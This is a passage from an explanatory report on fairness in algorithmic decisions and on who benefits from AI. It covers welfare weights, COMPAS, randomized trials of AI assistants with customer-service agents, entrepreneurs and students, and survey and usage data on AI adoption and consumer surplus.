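In one of their examples, which concerns affirmative action, two groups are equally large and half of each is productive. Members of the advantaged group start with an income of 1, and members of the disadvantaged group start with 0. A job adds 1. With a subsidy for hiring disadvantaged workers, an employer hires all of them and the productive half of the advantaged group, so everyone ends up with at least 1. If the government abolishes the subsidy, the employer hires only the productive people from both groups. Hiring now satisfies predictive parity, a rule that people hired from each group should be equally productive on average, but the unproductive half of the disadvantaged group, a quarter of the population, has an income of 0.

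Kasy and Abebe also analysed data on COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They estimated how much time defendants would spend in jail under three versions of the tool. The first raised white defendants' risk scores by one point and lowered Black defendants' scores by one. The second left the scores unchanged. The third predicted perfectly who would reoffend.

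| Version | Share of high scorers who reoffended (Black / white) | Average days in jail (Black / white) | Days between the 25th and 75th percentiles, all defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted scores | 67% / 55% | 49 / 37 | 24 |
| Actual scores | 64% / 60% | 53 / 29 | 25 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 66 / 43 | 60 |

Predictive parity improves with each row, as the reoffending rates in the first column of figures converge, but inequality in jail time grows. The racial gap roughly doubles between the first two versions and then stays at about 23 days, while the spread among all defendants more than doubles with perfect prediction.

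The jail figures are estimates that rest on the strong assumption that COMPAS scores are as good as random among defendants with the same recorded characteristics. The comparison also counts only defendants' time in jail. A full welfare analysis would include the people a perfect predictor might protect from crime.

Kasy and Abebe's other concern is power, or who chooses the goal that a system pursues. They propose working backwards from a system's decisions to the weights on different people's welfare that would justify them. Suppose two treatments cost the same, and a clinic treats patients who would gain two months of life but refuses others who would gain five. For this to be the best use of its money, an extra month must be worth more than two and a half times as much for the patients it treats as for those it refuses. Hu and Chen similarly prove that a classifier's decisions always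 match those of a planner with some set of weights. A company may therefore be using such weights even if it has never discussed social welfare.

### Who sets the weights

Theorists often leave the choice of welfare weights to an imagined planner. Heidari and colleagues instead ask the engineer to choose them while imagining being one of the people the system will decide about, without knowing which one. This could make an engineer more careful, but it gives the public no say, and two engineers could choose different weights. Hu and Chen think welfare weights are most useful when the government acts as planner, since it has an interest in fair distribution and can justify comparing one person's gains with another's.

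Governments already do this in cost-benefit analysis. In November 2023, the US Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its guide for agencies that analyse regulations. The revision allowed agencies to weight gains and losses by income:

Weight = (median income / person's income)^1.4

With these income weights, a dollar for someone on half the median income counts as $2.64, and a dollar for someone on twice the median counts as 38 cents. Suppose a regulation gives $1,000 to a person on twice the median income and costs a person on half the median $500. The result is a net gain of $500 without the weights, but a net loss of about $940 with them.

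In January 2025, President Trump ordered the office to revoke the 2023 version, which included the weights, and reinstate the 2003 version. Under that version, agencies are supposed to describe who gains and who loses, but they have no formula for weighting those gains and losses. The UK Treasury's Green Book, a guide to appraising public policies, also allows income weights. Its 2022 edition uses an exponent of 1.3, so a pound for someone on half the median income counts as £2.46.

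An agency could apply either formula to an AI system if it knew how much people at each income level gained or lost. Some disputes would remain, because the formulas weight people by income and ignore race and sex. Two people with the same income get the same weight even if one belongs to a group with a history of exclusion. A change of government can also change the weights, as the American reversal shows, even if the regulation affects the same people.

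### The case for equal treatment anyway

Defenders of parity can accept this mathematics and still insist on equal treatment, because people may be owed it whatever its effect on welfare. In Liang and Lu's medical example, the best policy refuses treatment to every ill person in group 0. One of them could object that the doctor denied her care because of other people's health. Telling her that the policy maximises average utility, or that her group does as well as the other, would not answer her objection. The objection is even stronger in criminal justice, where an innocent man jailed because of his race would still have a complaint however far the crime rate fell.

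Liang and Lu acknowledge that parity rules may have a good justification, but their result shows that the justification would have to come from something other than this kind of welfare function. An appeal to rights could justify parity as a duty to the people a system judges, but it would not make equal scores evidence that those people benefit. Rights can also require more than parity. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, points out that jailing people for crimes they might commit could be unjust even if the predictions treated every race alike.

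Discrimination law puts this view into practice. In the Manhart case of 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not make women pay more than men into a pension fund, even though women live longer on average. The law protected each woman from an accurate generalisation about her group. A designer who considered only average welfare might have missed her complaint.

The law restricts some ways of equalising results across groups. A bank may need a different credit threshold for each group to satisfy statistical parity, and Liu and colleagues note that such thresholds could face legal challenges. US employers may not adjust scores on hiring tests by race, even to equalise the results. Unequal results can still serve as evidence of discrimination, although a presidential order in April 2025 told federal agencies to make such cases a low priority.

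Parity's defenders also object that welfare analysis depends on disputable comparisons between people. Nobody can observe utility directly, so economists often estimate it from what people would pay, but a rich person can pay more than a poor one for the same relief from pain. An analyst must then choose φ, and the square root and the 0.8 power can lead to opposite conclusions. By contrast, checking statistical parity only requires counting the decisions in each group, which an outsider can repeat.

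This is a real advantage, but the other parity rules are harder to check. To test equalized odds, a bank would have to know which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. Someone must also choose between rules that conflict. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Yet COMPAS was calibrated, meaning that a given score implied about the same risk of reoffending for both races. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool generally cannot be calibrated and also have equal error rates. Choosing between these standards is a value judgement about which errors matter more, much like choosing φ.

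Narayanan thinks parity metrics are at best diagnostics that can warn that a system may be discriminating, and that designers should never treat them as constraints to satisfy. His example is automated hiring tools. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of no vendor that has let independent researchers check whether its tool predicts job performance. In one test, a video interview tool gave a candidate a much higher score after testers digitally added glasses or a bookshelf to the same video. A tool that chose applicants at random would also satisfy the parity definitions. Employers mostly use these products to fill low-paid jobs, so poorer people bear most of the harm, and a fairness test confined to a single tool cannot detect that disparity.

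### How far the results apply to chatbots

The theorems of Liang and Lu, Hu and Chen, and Liu and colleagues do not apply directly to a general-purpose chatbot answering questions, because it makes no allocation decision D to compare between groups, and there is often no single right answer Y. Narayanan also limits his essay to decision-making systems. The theorems become relevant when an institution uses a language model to make decisions about people, such as ranking job applicants. Researchers have begun to test models in that role.

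The conflict between parity and welfare should be milder for a chatbot that only gives advice. A bank with a limited budget may have to refuse one applicant to accept another, but giving one user a correct answer does not prevent another from getting one. Both goals would therefore support closing an accuracy gap by improving answers for the group that the model serves worse.

A developer could close an accuracy gap by making the model worse for the group it serves best, which is known as levelling down. If accuracy fell from 90% to 75% for one group and stayed at 75% for the other, performance disparity would disappear, but nobody would get better answers. Readers of a fairness benchmark therefore need to see each group's accuracy as well as the gap. HELM's perturbation fairness is less vulnerable to levelling down because it falls when a model makes more mistakes.

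Although Liu and colleagues' equations don't apply to chatbots, their point about delayed effects also does. If two groups of students get equally good answers from a chatbot but only one group learns from them, the difference may not appear until their exams months later.

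## Studies that measure who gains from using an AI system

Researchers have to follow students themselves to learn whether one group gains more from a chatbot than another. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact Requires Expanding and Strengthening Evaluation Standards*, complain that machine-learning researchers often consider their work finished once a system launches and don't check rigorously whether it helped anyone. Economists and education researchers have done more of these checks. AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger workers in some of their studies and widened it in others.

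### How a trial estimates the effect of access

A randomized trial estimates a treatment effect by using a lottery to decide who gets a system and who goes into the control group, which doesn't. Without the system, both groups would have had the same average outcomes, apart from chance differences that shrink as the sample grows. Any difference beyond chance is therefore due to access.

People who have access to an AI system don't always use it. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial among 5,940 customer-service agents on Taobao, the shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba. About half of the agents, chosen at random, got an assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen language models that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. On an average day, agents with access used its suggestions in 28.7% of their chats. Access cut the time needed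 to identify a problem by 3.2 seconds per chat. If the assistant made no difference when agents ignored it, it saved about 11 seconds (3.2 ÷ 0.287) in each chat where they used it. Comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because agents with lower customer ratings used the assistant more.

A company deciding whether to pay for an assistant needs to know the effect of giving workers access to it, including those who will ignore it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a list of 33 recommendations, recommends this effect as the main result and the effect of use as a secondary check. Nobody has tested whether following the guidelines improves studies, but most of the advice comes from fields with long experience of trials.

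A trial can also underestimate the effect of using a system, because chatbots are free and easy to reach and people in the control group may use one too. If everyone with access uses the system, and 40% of the control group secretly uses one that is just as good, the trial will measure only 60% of the effect.

To compare how much two groups benefit, a study has to subtract the effect in one group from the effect in the other. A statistically significant effect in only one group is not enough to show that the groups differ. Suppose a system raises test scores by 6 points among graduates and 4 points among non-graduates, each with a margin of error of 5 points. Only the effect among graduates is clearly above zero. But the difference between the effects is 2 points, with a margin of error of about 7, so the trial is not good evidence that graduates gained more.

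Differences in benefit between groups are hard to measure. If two groups are equally large, the estimate for each uses half the sample, and the difference between them includes the uncertainty of both estimates. Measuring the difference as precisely as the overall effect takes about four times as many people. If the difference is half as large as the overall effect, a trial needs about 16 times as many people to have the same chance of detecting it.

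### When access arrives in stages

Companies often give a system to some workers before others. Researchers can then use the workers who are still waiting as a control group, even without random assignment. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) used this approach to study 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for a large US software company. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company introduced a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-3 that suggested replies based on the agents' chats with customers.

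Agents with the tool resolved 2.5 problems an hour, and agents who never got it resolved 1.7. But the first group had already been resolving 2.0 an hour before they got the tool, so the gap of 0.8 exaggerates its effect. A method called difference-in-differences deals with this by comparing changes. Suppose one agent goes from 2.0 problems an hour in October to 2.5 in November, after getting the tool, while a colleague who is still waiting goes from 1.8 to 2.0. The estimated effect is the first change minus the second, or 0.3. With thousands of agents and many months, the same idea becomes a regression:

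y_it = α_i + δ_t + β AI_it + γ X_it + ε_it

y_it is agent i's output in month t. The term α_i covers lasting differences between agents, δ_t covers anything that affects all agents in a given month, such as tax season, and γ is the effect of the agent's experience, X_it. AI_it is 1 once the agent has the tool and 0 before, so β is the tool's effect, and ε_it is whatever remains. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated β at 0.30 problems an hour, a gain of 15%.

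The method works only if agents with the tool would otherwise have improved at the same rate as those still waiting. Managers chose who went first, and if they had picked the agents who were improving fastest, the estimate would be too high. Some evidence is reassuring. The order depended partly on the schedules of the two people who ran the training. When the researchers used the date an agent's team first got the tool, instead of the agent's own date, the estimated effect rose to 0.55. A pilot trial that used a lottery, with about 50 agents, gave similar results to the main study. But the researchers had no data on its control group, so they compared the lottery's winners with every other agent who lacked the tool and lost the benefit of random assignment.

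The guidelines recommend that statements of results name the people, the system, the comparison and the period. In that form, this study's result is roughly that access to a GPT-3 tool in 2020 and 2021 raised the number of problems support agents at one software company resolved per hour by about 15%, compared with agents who did not have it. This result does not cover pay, other jobs or later models.

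### Where weaker workers gained most

The least skilled fifth of the support agents resolved 36% more problems an hour with the tool, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. Less skilled and less experienced agents as a whole gained about 30%. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

The likely reason is that the tool passed on the methods of the best agents. Its developer had trained it on past chats and given extra weight to those of top performers. Once they had the tool, less skilled agents began to write more like skilled ones. Some of them also seem to have learned from it. When the tool broke down, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. Breakdowns were rare, however, and the estimates are imprecise.

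The top agents, whose chats supplied much of the tool's expertise, gained little from it. The share of problems they resolved and their customers' satisfaction both fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool distracted them or led them to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. The study has no data on individual pay, but managers estimated that performance bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's earnings, so faster agents may have earned more, unless the company raised its targets.

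The Alibaba trial, which ran for four weeks in early 2024, found a similar pattern. Agents with low customer ratings improved most. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem. These agents used the assistant less than others, so blind trust in it was probably not the cause. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how these agents handled several chats at once. All the agents in the trial had less than a year's experience, so even the top performers were newcomers. Two of the six researchers work for Alibaba.

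Average customer ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale, but customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days.

Both studies compare people who do the same job, and hiring tends to screen out the least qualified. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of people. In late 2025, the researchers asked 1,174 Argentine adults to solve a business problem by studying several sources of information and answering an email from a boss. They randomly chose who could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They measured results in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores are spread.

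| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without the assistant | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Effect of access | +1.242 | +0.834 | |
| Score with the assistant | 1.242 | 1.381 | 0.139 |

The assistant closed about three-quarters of the gap between people who had completed more than half of a degree or similar course and people with less education. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about the problem without help. Among less educated people, those who had used the assistant scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who had not, so they kept a small part of their gain. But they were again further behind more educated people who had also used it, by 0.200 standard deviations.

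Leigh (2026) uses this experiment in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* to argue that AI could narrow wage gaps, even if owners of capital gain more than workers. The experiment itself didn't narrow pay gaps, because Cruces and colleagues paid participants according to their rank among people with the same education and the same access, to be fair to those who had lost the lottery. A third of each group received nothing, a third received half the maximum and a third received all of it. The average payment was therefore the same with and without the assistant, although people with it did much better work. They gained a lot if Y in the formula for B_i is the quality of someone's work, but nothing on average if Y is income.

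Trials in well-paid professions have also found that weaker performers gain more. Cruces and colleagues describe an experiment with 758 management consultants in which GPT-4 improved performance by about 43% for those who started in the lower half and 17% for those in the upper half. In law, a 2023 study of an exam found that AI helped the weakest students most. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) reports a later experiment in which o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, and Vincent AI, a legal research tool, both improved the quality of legal work on most tasks. Clients could benefit from this through better results or lower bills, or law firms could keep the gain as profit.

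### Where the gap widened

Otis, Clarke and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, ran a five-month trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, some of whom were randomly given a business adviser based on GPT-4. The trial measured revenue and profit, which are better indicators of how people fare than a score on a set task. The published version reports no detectable average effect. The assistant reduced the performance of businesses that had been doing badly by nearly 10%, but may have improved the performance of those that had been doing well by over 15%.

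Stronger and weaker entrepreneurs asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of the field, explains that stronger entrepreneurs were more likely to act on advice specific to their business, while weaker ones were more likely to follow generic recommendations. A generic tip such as "lower your prices" may help many shops but ruin one that already charges too little.

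Roldán-Monés found a widening gap in a university debating competition (*When GenAI Increases Inequality*, *Management Science*, November 2026). According to his 2024 working paper, 142 students at two Spanish institutions held a first round of debates without AI in spring 2023. Half of them, chosen by lottery, then received 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT (running on GPT-3.5 at the time) and could use it to prepare for the remaining rounds. Judges who knew nothing about the experiment scored recordings of the debates.

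ChatGPT raised the average score by 2.2%, which could easily be chance. But students with merit scholarships improved by 12%, while the others improved by an insignificant 1.7%. Similarly, students who had scored in the top half in the first round gained 5.2%, while those in the bottom half gained nothing. ChatGPT helped weaker students present their case more clearly but did not help them on the judges' other four criteria, such as refuting an opponent.

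In education, AI can also widen gaps by harming some students more than others. Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran a trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large US public university, reported in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and activity on the course website by 0.90. The estimated fall in grades was larger for students who were the first in their family to attend university. One possible reason for the lower grades is that students with the tutor did less of their other coursework.

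Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, found that people gained on average from using a language model to teach themselves a technical subject. But participants who scored low on "AIC", the study's measure of skill in working with AI, gained little or did worse than they would have with ordinary materials.

### Why the results differ

*Verified, not generated* (2026) offers an explanation that fits most of these studies. AI narrows gaps between users when it supplies expertise that weaker users lack, or when its output on the task is reliably good. It widens them, or does harm, when users must decide which output to accept. The consultant experiment is the best evidence for this because it varied the task but kept the profession and the model the same. On a task beyond GPT-4's ability, consultants who used it were less likely to reach the right answer than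 those who worked without it.

The support agents also had to judge the tool's advice, and followed only 38% of its suggestions, yet the weakest agents gained the most. The need to judge advice therefore cannot fully explain the difference. Another reason may be that support agents find out sooner when they have followed bad advice. They see the customer's reply within minutes, while a shopkeeper may need weeks to learn how a new price has affected profits.

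In explaining who gains, Roldán-Monés emphasises whether people can copy the AI's answer. A weak writer can paste in a good paragraph, but debaters have to understand an argument well enough to defend it. The Argentine results fit this explanation, since participants could send the boss a reply that the assistant had mostly written.

Who gains may also depend on whether people choose their own tasks. Customers decided what the support agents worked on, and Cruces and colleagues gave everyone the same problem. The Kenyan entrepreneurs had to choose which of their problems to tackle, and someone who chooses well will get more out of the same assistant. This may also help explain conflicting results among software developers. Cruces and colleagues cite three field experiments, with a total of 4,867 developers, in which less experienced developers gained more from an AI coding assistant. They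 also cite data on more than 160,000 developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones. The developers in the second group had decided for themselves whether and how to use AI. Experienced developers may have chosen better uses for it, or those who adopted it may have differed from the rest in ways the data do not show.

Each study also defines skill differently. One uses speed and customer satisfaction, another uses education, and others use past business results or a scholarship. A student in the weaker half of a business school debating class might be in the more educated half of the Argentine sample.

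Most of these explanations come from comparing studies that differ in model, country, task and outcome at once, so they remain hypotheses. Testing them requires changing one feature at a time. Anand and Idan did this by giving some participants conceptual maps, which show how a subject's ideas fit together. The maps made participants' results more equal, which suggests that a product's design can affect who gains from it.

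The evidence is mixed on who would gain most from a cover-letter assistant. A job seeker who writes badly can copy a fluent letter, so she should gain more than one who writes well. But she also has to notice if the assistant has invented a qualification, and decide which jobs to apply for.

### How many people an average can hide

Suppose 60% of people with access to the cover-letter assistant find work within three months, compared with 50% of people without it. It would be natural to conclude that the assistant helped 10% of people and made no difference to the rest. The trial is equally consistent with a much more mixed result. Each person belongs to one of four types, depending on what would happen to them with and without the assistant:

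| Type of person | If the assistant harms nobody | If it harms as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Finds work either way | 50% | 10% |
| Finds work only with the assistant (helped) | 10% | 50% |
| Finds work only without it (harmed) | 0% | 40% |
| Finds work in neither case | 40% | 0% |

Both columns produce success rates of 60% with access and 50% without. The share of people who gained therefore lies anywhere between 10% and 50%, and the assistant may have cost up to 40% of people a job they would otherwise have found. A larger sample would not narrow the range, because the trial observes each person either with the assistant or without it, never both. If p₁ is the success rate with access and p₀ the rate without it, the limits are:

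max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share helped ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

The share harmed is the share helped minus the treatment effect.

Results for separate groups can narrow the range of possible shares helped and harmed. Suppose half the participants are experienced applicants, whose success rate rises from 50% to 90% with the assistant, and half are inexperienced applicants, whose rate falls from 50% to 30%. The overall rates are still 60% with the assistant and 50% without it. But the assistant must have harmed at least a fifth of the inexperienced applicants. Across all participants, it harmed between 10% and 30% and helped between 20% and 40%. Without the breakdown, nobody could be sure that it had harmed anyone. In the Kenyan trial, one group lost out even though the average effect was near zero.

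Researchers can sometimes observe the same person with and without the assistant, for example by having her write one letter each way. This works for short tasks, as long as she doesn't learn from the first one, but not for finding a job, because she can't repeat the same search under the same conditions.

### Chance findings

Testing many groups makes it easy to find a difference that isn't there. By the usual standard, a result counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. If an AI system affects nobody, a researcher who tests 20 unrelated groups still has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant result. Under the guidelines, researchers should therefore name the groups in advance and use a threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI. The lower threshold cuts the 64% chance to about 10%, but the trial needs roughly 70% more people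 to have the same chance of detecting a real effect.

Liu, Sweet and colleagues found a fall of 0.29 standard deviations across all courses, which is not statistically significant even at the usual 5% level. The trial also compared course sections, and because students in a section share an instructor and a timetable, it is less informative than a trial with 2,379 unconnected students would be.

Roldán-Monés registered his question about inequality before the debates, so he did not choose it after seeing the results. The study's weakness is its small sample of 142 students. A simple comparison between two halves of the sample has a margin of error of about a third of a standard deviation. Within the top-scoring half, the margin is almost half a standard deviation, about the same as the effect of 0.47 he found there. His estimates should be somewhat more precise than this because each student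 debated several times.

Small trials also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because only a large estimate can be distinguished from noise. According to the guidelines, replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the original ones. The Argentine experiment's estimates are less likely to be exaggerated, since it had eight times as many participants and its researchers defined the two education groups in advance.

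### People outside the trial

A trial can exaggerate a system's benefits if people with access gain at the control group's expense. This could have happened in the debating competition, where students with ChatGPT sometimes faced students without it. Suppose the two groups would otherwise split 100 such debates evenly, but ChatGPT turns five of its users' losses into wins, so they win 55 and their opponents win 45. The measured difference would be 10 percentage points, although ChatGPT raised its users' win rate by only five points and lowered their opponents' by five.

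The same problem arises if job seekers in a trial compete for the same vacancies. One remedy the guidelines recommend is to hold the lottery between whole groups, such as towns. If researchers offer the assistant to everyone looking for work in some towns and nobody in others, they can see whether more people find work in total. But the sample is then a few dozen towns instead of thousands of people, so researchers can detect only large effects.

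A company whose new support agents are 30% faster might hire more of them or need fewer, so the effects can spread beyond the agents themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that fewer new agents left their jobs after getting the tool, but they had no data on hiring or wages. Measuring effects on jobs and incomes across the economy requires other kinds of evidence.

### Results about models that no longer exist

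The debating study was published in *Management Science* more than three and a half years after the debates, and the support-agent study more than four years after most agents got the tool. By then, developers had replaced GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 several times. The Argentine experiment is the most recent of those with a named model, but even its model is now well behind the best available.

How far the older results apply to newer models depends on what caused them. A better model might help the weaker Kenyan entrepreneurs if they lost money because GPT-4's generic advice was poor. It might help them less if the problem was that they could not tell which advice suited their business, and stronger entrepreneurs could then pull further ahead. Cruces and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which inequality can rise and then fall, or the reverse, as AI improves. In the support rollout, agents who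 joined later got a more recent version of the tool and had similar first-month gains to those who joined earlier, but the versions were only months apart.

An organisation can get newer evidence by running its own trial. An employment office with 400 clients and money for 200 AI subscriptions could allocate them by lottery, which would also be a fair way to ration them. The office could then estimate the effect on the share of clients who find work to within about 10 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a large average effect but not to identify which clients gained.

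## Evidence on who uses AI and who keeps the gains

A trial can't show how many people in a country use AI, or whether the participants' gains cause losses for people outside the trial. Researchers study these questions with surveys, companies' usage records, payroll data and national accounts. These sources cover many more people than a trial does, but access to AI wasn't randomly assigned, so they are better at describing who uses AI than at showing how it affected them.

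### Who uses AI

Gallup surveyed more than 17,000 US workers for *The American Job Quality Study* (2026) and found that 41% have a "quality job". Its definition covers fair pay and benefits, a safe and respectful workplace, chances to grow, a say in decisions and a sustainable schedule. Among employees who use AI at least weekly, 52% have such a job, compared with 32% of those who never use it. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, reports that 28% of employees use AI weekly and 54% have not used it at work.

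The 20-point gap might mean that AI improves jobs, or that people with good jobs are more likely to get AI. In Gallup's article on the results, *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, Jones (2026) leans towards the second explanation, describing AI users as more likely to "already hold quality jobs". The percentages support this explanation if they all describe the same group of workers. In that case, about half of the remaining 18%, who use AI less than weekly, must have quality jobs, which is about the same share as among weekly users. If AI were improving people's jobs, regular users should be more likely to have quality jobs than occasional users.

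Human Resources Director's *Workers who skip AI tools are paying for it with their jobs* (2026) reports Gallup data in which people who don't use AI were more likely to be laid off, especially in tech. The headline implies that not using AI caused the layoffs, but employers may have given AI tools mainly to staff they meant to keep, or cut jobs in departments that had little use for AI.

Surveys agree that better-off and better-educated people use AI more, although they ask different questions:

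| People surveyed | Question | Higher group | Lower group |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30,000 US households, June 2025 | Has anyone in the household used AI in the past two months? | 77% (income of $150,000 or more) | 42% (income under $25,000) |
| US workers, March 2026 | Have you used AI at work to interpret, translate or summarise? | 46% (bachelor's degree or higher) | 16% (high school or less) |
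| 1,533 US workers, June 2026 | Do you use AI at work at least monthly? | 54% (white-collar) | 21% (blue-collar) |

The figures in the first row come from a Census Bureau survey, as reported in Bailey (2026), *Who Benefits From AI?*, which describes them as the share of adults who used AI. But USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* explains that respondents answered for everyone in their household. This can exaggerate the income gap, because richer households tend to contain more adults. If each adult independently has a 42% chance of using AI, a respondent living alone will answer yes 42% of the time, and one living with another adult will answer yes 66% of the time. The gap between individuals is probably smaller than 35 points.

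The second row avoids this problem because the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports people's answers about their own work. Overall, 55% had used AI for at least one of 11 tasks. Among those who used AI at work, men were also more likely than women to have used it every day in the past week (30% versus 17%).

The third row comes from Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026). Groundwork is an advocacy group that campaigns on economic inequality, but the polling company Ipsos carried out the survey and weighted it to national benchmarks. Half of workers earning under $50,000 without a college degree never use AI at work, while 80% of college graduates use it at least occasionally. When asked who would benefit from widespread use of AI at work, 6% of workers expected most or all of the benefits to go to workers, and 51% expected them to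 go mostly or entirely to business owners and executives. These predictions could be wrong, and they are better evidence of how much workers trust their employers than of how the gains will be divided.

Education is hard to separate from income because graduates earn more. In *Rich more likely to use AI study finds*, Sai Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed a Pew Research Center survey of 10,087 US adults. Education and income both predicted AI use, but education was the stronger predictor. This suggests that making chatbots cheaper would not be enough to close the gap. However, the survey dates from 2022, when most people met AI through features such as film recommendations and often did not recognise it as AI, so it is weak evidence about who now pays for a chatbot or uses one at work.

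Estimates of how many people use AI depend heavily on the survey question. The Washington Times (2026) reports that one in four workers told the Federal Reserve in October 2025 that they used generative AI on the job. The Census Bureau's figure of 55% is higher partly because it is more recent and partly because its examples of AI included voice recognition. Among businesses, the rate was only 17% to 20% in the six months to May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Most businesses are small, and larger ones use AI more, so the share of workers whose employer uses AI is higher than the share of employers that use it.

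### What users say they gain

In the March 2026 survey, the Census Bureau asked people who had used AI at work in the past week how many extra hours they would have needed without it. A quarter said less than one, 31% said one or two, and 30% said three or more. Another 13% said AI had saved them no time or made their work take longer. Income is linked both to using AI and to feeling that it helps. In the earlier household survey, 53% of AI users with incomes above $150,000 said AI made them more productive, compared with 30% of those with incomes under $25,000.

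People can misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced software developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Some survey respondents also answer carelessly. Epoch AI, a research group, asked people which AI services they used and included an invented one called Clarity AI. Over three rounds, the group removed 43 responses from people who claimed to use Clarity AI.

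Even an accurate figure for hours saved wouldn't show who gains, because the Census Bureau's question doesn't distinguish workers who go home early from those whose employers give them more work for the same pay.

### What companies' usage records add

AI companies can study use through their own records instead of relying on people's memories. Anthropic (2026) analysed a million conversations with its Claude models from one week in February for the March edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. After adjusting for population, the top 20 countries accounted for 48% of use, up from 45% in the previous edition. Within the United States, the top 10 states' share fell from 40% to 38%. Anthropic estimated that at the current pace US states would reach roughly equal use per person in five to nine years, up from its previous estimate of two to five.

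Richer countries use Claude more. In an earlier analysis, Anthropic found that countries with 1% higher income per person had 0.7% higher use per working-age person. If that relationship holds across the whole range of incomes, a country with ten times the income per person of another uses Claude about five times as much per working-age person.

OpenAI's account of ChatGPT is more optimistic. Its *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that countries in Latin America, Africa and Oceania that started with low use per person are catching up, and that Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica have risen most in the rankings. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows that the number of weekly users has grown fastest in less developed countries since July 2023.

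Both companies may be right about their own products. ChatGPT has more than a billion users, many of them on free or cheap plans, while a large share of Claude's use is for programming. But fast growth can hide a widening gap. If use rises from 1% to 5% of people in a poor country and from 20% to 40% in a rich one, it has grown fivefold in the poor country and only doubled in the rich one, but the gap has widened from 19 to 35 percentage points. Rankings have a similar weakness, because a country can rise by overtaking the country ranked just above it while falling further behind the leaders.

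The two companies' users also differ by sex. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that 52% of ChatGPT users whose names indicated their sex had typically female names in July 2025, up from 37% in January 2024. Women were only 12% of the roughly 9,700 Claude users whose survey answers Anthropic (2026) linked to their usage for the June edition of the Economic Index. About 30% of those surveyed users worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees. Someone who read only the Claude data would think that women had largely missed out on AI.

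In the same survey, 86% of Claude users said AI made them faster, and 57% said it made their skills more valuable. Anthropic left out people with fewer than five sessions during the study period, many of whom may have found Claude less useful.

Usage records are more informative about the kind of work people do with AI. Work conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as much computing as those from the worst-paid third, measured by how much text Claude read and wrote. People doing better-paid work seem to get more out of each conversation with Claude, or at least to put more into it. But Anthropic infers the occupation from the task, so a nurse who asks for help with her website counts as a web developer.

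Skill in using AI may widen the gap further. In the March edition, which used Claude to judge whether conversations were successful, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, or 4 points after Anthropic adjusted for differences such as task, country and model. If people improve with practice, those who start early will stay ahead. But satisfied users are more likely to stay, which could produce the same pattern even if nobody improved.

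Outsiders cannot check most of this, because the companies hold the conversations and decide which summaries to publish. OpenAI's country data cover only accounts that individuals manage themselves, so the data omit people who use ChatGPT through an employer's account. The disclosures that Raman and colleagues want from companies would fill some of these gaps.

### What AI is worth to its users

Economists measure a product's value to its users by consumer surplus, the difference between what it is worth to them and what they pay. If a job seeker would pay up to $50 a month for a cover-letter assistant that costs $20, her surplus is $30 a month. Many people use chatbots for free, so their whole benefit is surplus, and none of it appears in sales figures.

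To estimate surplus, researchers offer people money to give up a product. In a typical choice experiment, each participant gets a randomly chosen offer, such as $50 to go without chatbots for a month, and accepts or refuses. The share who refuse each offer shows how many people value the product at more than that amount. Researchers often carry out some of the offers so that participants have a reason to answer honestly.

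*AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (Collis and Brynjolfsson, 2025) applies this method to generative AI in the United States. Users wanted an average of $98 to give it up for a month. Multiplied by 82 million users and 12 months, this comes to about $97 billion for 2024. The main providers earned about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States that year, so on these figures most of the value went to users. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a more recent estimate of $172 billion a year by early 2026 and reports that the median value per user tripled in a year.

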